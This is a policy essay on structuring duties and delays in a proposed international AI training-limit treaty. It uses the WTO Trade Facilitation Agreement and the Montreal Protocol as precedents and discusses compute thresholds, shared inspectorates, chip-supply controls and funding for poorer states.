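The Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in February 2017, aims to speed up trade through measures such as publishing import rules online and letting traders send all their documents to one place. Developed members had to comply from the start. Other members sorted their own duties into three categories. They had to carry out Category A duties immediately, or within a year if they were among the least developed countries. They could delay Category B duties until a date they chose, and Category C duties until they had had both more time and outside help.

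A member that still lacks the capacity for a Category B or C duty doesn't have to carry it out until it acquires that capacity. The WTO's usual penalties back the agreement, but other members must wait eight years after such a duty begins before bringing a formal dispute about it against a least developed country.

Members of the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, including rich ones, have carried out 89.6% of their commitments, according to the WTO's *Implementation commitments by grouping (developed, developing and LDC Members)*. For developing and least developed members, the figure was 83.7% in February 2026, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026). By June, 23 members had completed about 160 measures early, but about a third of all Category C measures were due between 2026 and 2030, according to Freight News' *Members discuss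 proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026). Some members have given themselves much longer. One schedule in the WTO database has aid-dependent duties that run until December 2040.

These percentages probably overstate the progress. Once a member's final date passes, the database counts the duty as done, even if the government has formally said that it isn't. *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, compares the official record with separate assessments of 26 developing and least developed countries. In 77% of cases a country had done less than the record showed, and in 12% it had done more. Many governments set their dates before the pandemic and never revised them, which explains part of the mismatch.

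Support for trade facilitation has also declined over the past five years, according to UNCTAD. In 2025, 41% of the national committees that oversee the reforms did nothing to raise money, although most said they needed to do more. Many have too few staff to write funding proposals, which donors may reject anyway, so a state that needs help building capacity can be unable to apply for it.

Letting countries choose their own dates is reasonable for customs reform because a slow country bears much of the loss itself. UNCTAD cites a study estimating that the agreement has cut trade costs by 1.5–4% on average, so a government that delays loses some of that saving. But a government that gives itself ten more years to restrict dangerous AI training could earn money from foreign developers in the meantime, while other countries share the risk.

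### What a delay would allow

A useful test for delaying an AI duty is whether somebody could use the delay to do serious harm that other parties couldn't prevent. Most administrative duties pass. If a state sends incident reports in the wrong format for two years, other governments can convert them. If it has no national testing institute, another country's institute can test models for it. A limit on training fails the test because a developer could produce a dangerous model in a single training run while exempt.

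| Duty | Could it wait? | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Common reporting format | Two or three years | Other parties convert the reports |
| National testing institute | Several years | Foreign or regional institutes run the tests |
| Team to investigate incidents | A few years | A shared team helps on request |
| Contact office | No | Warnings might reach nobody |
| Register of large AI data centres | No | Developers could build unmonitored sites |
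| Limit on training | No | Developers could complete banned runs |

Suppose the agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. That is about 40% of an H100's peak speed at a precision that developers commonly use. A cluster of 100,000 chips then does 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 289 days. The next table shows how many complete runs a single cluster could fit into a three-year exemption or a ten-year one like the Montreal Protocol's.

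| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Runs in three years | Runs in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 37 | 126 |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 3 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 0 | 1 |

The assumed speed is cautious, since the MIRI draft's figures imply a rate about two and a half times as high.

These numbers also understate what a developer could achieve late in the exemption. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, it will be 1/27 of today's level after three years. A cluster of 10,000 chips could then train, in about 11 days, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

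Instead of finding a suitable data centre in an exempt state, a developer could build one. Using Finke's figure of four months for construction, it could finish a run there about five months after starting work. Any longer exemption would give developers an opportunity to move. Power, security and the supply of chips would slow many of them down, but the exemption would still attract the companies that most wanted to avoid the rules.

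A training limit can apply to every party from the first day without burdening the poorest much. A state with no large data centre can pass a short law that bans training runs above the limit, and it has almost nothing to inspect. It needs specialists only when someone wants to import a large number of chips.

### Role instead of income

Negotiators could therefore base each state's duties on the five roles rather than on its income. China would get no delay, while Kenya could spend several years building up an institute. A wealthy state with no AI industry would have few duties beyond the basic ones.

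Montreal's Article 5 used both approaches. To qualify for the delay, a country had to be developing and keep its CFC consumption per person below the limit. An AI agreement could similarly give a developing state extra time to meet administrative duties if its largest site has fewer than, say, 1,000 leading chips. The state would take on stricter duties when it crossed that limit.

A state could have no significant data centre at one annual review and a frontier site by the next. The stricter duties would therefore have to start before the chips arrive, when a company applies for a building permit, a large grid connection or a licence to import the chips. The import licence is probably the best trigger, since a data centre cannot run without chips.

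Developers could respond by spreading chips across several small sites or neighbouring states. The limit should therefore apply to the total computation in a run, wherever it takes place, and treat related companies as one. A host state with only a few officials can't establish who controls five apparently unrelated companies in different countries unless other parties share ownership and sales records.

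### Shared inspectors

A host state can also borrow the specialists it lacks. Suppose 20 states each have one large data centre, and checking a site takes four inspectors one week every month. If every state hired its own team, they would need 80 inspectors in total, each busy for only about a quarter of the working year. Five shared teams, with 20 inspectors in total, could make the same 240 visits a year and still have a few weeks for leave and training.

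Shared teams would gain experience faster than a new national office and should make fewer honest mistakes. A country would also be less likely to lose its only expert to a company. But inspectors who visit monthly can't see what happens on the other days, so they would still need chip records or monitoring equipment that keeps working between visits. Without them, by the arithmetic above, 100,000 chips could complete a banned run between two inspections.

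Another reason to share the cost of monitoring, according to MIRI, is that the expense could discourage small countries from joining. They usually have smaller intelligence services, and monitoring is expensive relative to the size of their economies. MIRI suggests that the wealthier parties pay for technical assistance. It also expects the United States, China and other large economies to do much of the early monitoring, so a small state that joined later would find most of the system already working.

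The host government's law on inspectors' access should also require a data centre to suspend a run if its owner refuses to let them in. Otherwise the inspectors might discover a violation within a week and then wait months for a ministry that has no legal power to stop it. A regional organisation could employ the inspectors if governments didn't want American or Chinese officials in their buildings, although the United States and China would then need to trust its findings.

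### Rules that follow the developer and the chips

A developer's home state often has more power over a training run than the country where the run takes place, because the home state can punish the company's managers, examine its accounts and question its engineers. If every party banned its own companies from exceeding the training limit anywhere in the world, an American developer would gain little by renting a data centre in a state with a weak regulator.

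MIRI would extend this principle to individuals. Under its proposal, parties would forbid their citizens and organisations from funding, hosting, supervising or equipping banned research abroad, and from teaching or publishing material that enables it. The proposal would also fund safer work for former AI researchers, making it more expensive for an outside state to recruit them. Funding this work is a better idea than the broad ban on teaching, which would be hard to define and could criminalise ordinary university work. Violations of a ban on funding, supplying or directing a specific training run would be much easier to prove.

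Home-state control fails if the company's own government wants the project to succeed. A developer could also move its headquarters to a state outside the agreement, or a party could secretly cooperate with one. Chip suppliers could partly address these problems by selling large quantities only to registered data centres, and by stopping deliveries and repairs if a site refused inspection. As MIRI points out, an outside state's existing chips would also wear out, but that takes years, while a working cluster can complete a training run in weeks or months.

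The home state, the host and the supplier should therefore have overlapping duties. If the host has no inspectors, the home state can still refuse permission, or the supplier can refuse chips. If the developer comes from a non-party, the supplier and the host can stop it. Overlapping duties don't help much against a non-party that makes its own chips and protects its own developer, but neither would a stricter regulator in a small host state.

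### Duties that wait for money

Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol and Category C of the Trade Facilitation Agreement both make allowances for poor states that may be unable to comply until they receive help. The same approach works well for an AI agreement's requirements on institutes, incident teams and reporting systems. If donors don't pay for the training they promised, the state shouldn't face a penalty for having no trained staff.

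The same rule would be dangerous if applied to a limit on training. A government that wanted its companies to use an exempt host could delay its contribution. The host might also prefer to remain unprepared if its exemption brought in investment. Neither would have to break the agreement openly, since its terms would excuse them both until the money came.

A better rule would delay the risky activity instead of the state's duty to monitor it. A state without inspectors would not be in breach, but it could not receive chips for a large AI data centre until a national or shared team was ready to monitor the site. The state would then have good reason to accept help quickly, and any company that wanted to build there would have good reason to support this. To prevent donors from using the rule to keep poorer states out of the industry, the agreement could guarantee a shared team within a fixed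 period, such as six months.

The company could also pay for its own supervision. A levy of 0.5% on the price of 100,000 chips would raise about $16 million. If an inspector cost $200,000 a year, including travel and equipment, that would pay for nearly 80 inspectors for a year. The levy should go to the shared inspectorate, because money paid into the host's general budget might never reach the inspectors, and a company that paid inspectors directly might influence them. States without data centres would raise nothing this way, but their contact offices and incident teams would need much less money.

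### Sovereignty

Governments may object that they would have to admit foreign inspectors and give up future projects to control a danger that American and Chinese companies created. Stauffacher replies that agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country does not meaningfully restrict any country's development. He also wants the rules to depend on what a system can do, not on who built it.

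This reply is convincing for a ban on helping people build biological weapons. It is less convincing for a general limit on training. Although the limit would apply to everyone equally, the leading developers would keep the models and expertise they already have, and countries hoping to catch up would be held back.

The parties could reduce this unfairness by changing who goes first. The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances years before poorer ones. The training limit can't have a similar delay, but inspection could begin in the United States and China, and other host states could wait to open new large sites until inspectors had gained experience in those two countries. The two leading states would then be the first to take on the burdens of inspection and reveal secrets to inspectors. They might refuse, but smaller states would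 then at least know what kind of agreement they were being asked to join.

A government that controls chip supplies could also cite safety when it refuses sales over an unrelated dispute. The Montreal Protocol, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, offers a small but useful precedent. A developing country that couldn't obtain enough of the controlled chemicals before its own limits took effect could notify the secretariat, and the other parties had to consider the matter at their next meeting. An AI agreement could give a state that had passed its inspections a similar right to challenge a refusal to sell it chips. Decisions would have to come faster than a yearly meeting allows. The United States would probably insist on a national security exception, which would need limits for the right to have much effect.

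### Unpaid promises

Developing countries have good reason to doubt promises of technology and money, such as the one in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even the Montreal Protocol's fund now faces a shortfall. In November 2026 a technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23–1.69 billion in 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The parties agreed on $695 million, about 41–57% of that estimate. Only $360 million was new money, and the rest came from unspent funds, as allAfrica later reported.

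The fund still had unspent money, and the Environmental Investigation Agency had complained in late 2025 that spending was too slow. Rich countries may therefore have thought a smaller contribution was enough, even though developing countries still had too few finished projects. An AI fund would have to help governments prepare projects as well as pay for them, because small offices may otherwise leave the money unused.

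Paying in advance would make the promise of support easier to believe. Wealthier parties could put the first three years of support into a common fund before the agreement took effect. The parties could also agree that a state's institute and reporting duties would start a set time after it received its share. If later payments stopped, those duties could pause. The training limit would still apply, so a donor couldn't create a place exempt from it by failing to pay.

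Poorer states most want to use the technology, and money for inspectors would still do little to help them do so. MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses. Stauffacher proposes supporting open models that countries could adapt to their own languages and laws, and regional computing centres shared by several governments. A centre with 2,000 H100 chips would cost about $60 million for the chips alone. At the speed assumed above, it would take about four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so it could do a great deal of useful work but would not be an easy place for a banned run.

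But that depends on where the limit is set. Under the MIRI draft, the same centre could exceed the much lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks. It would then need constant monitoring, and the parties might decide they could safely offer only several hundred chips.
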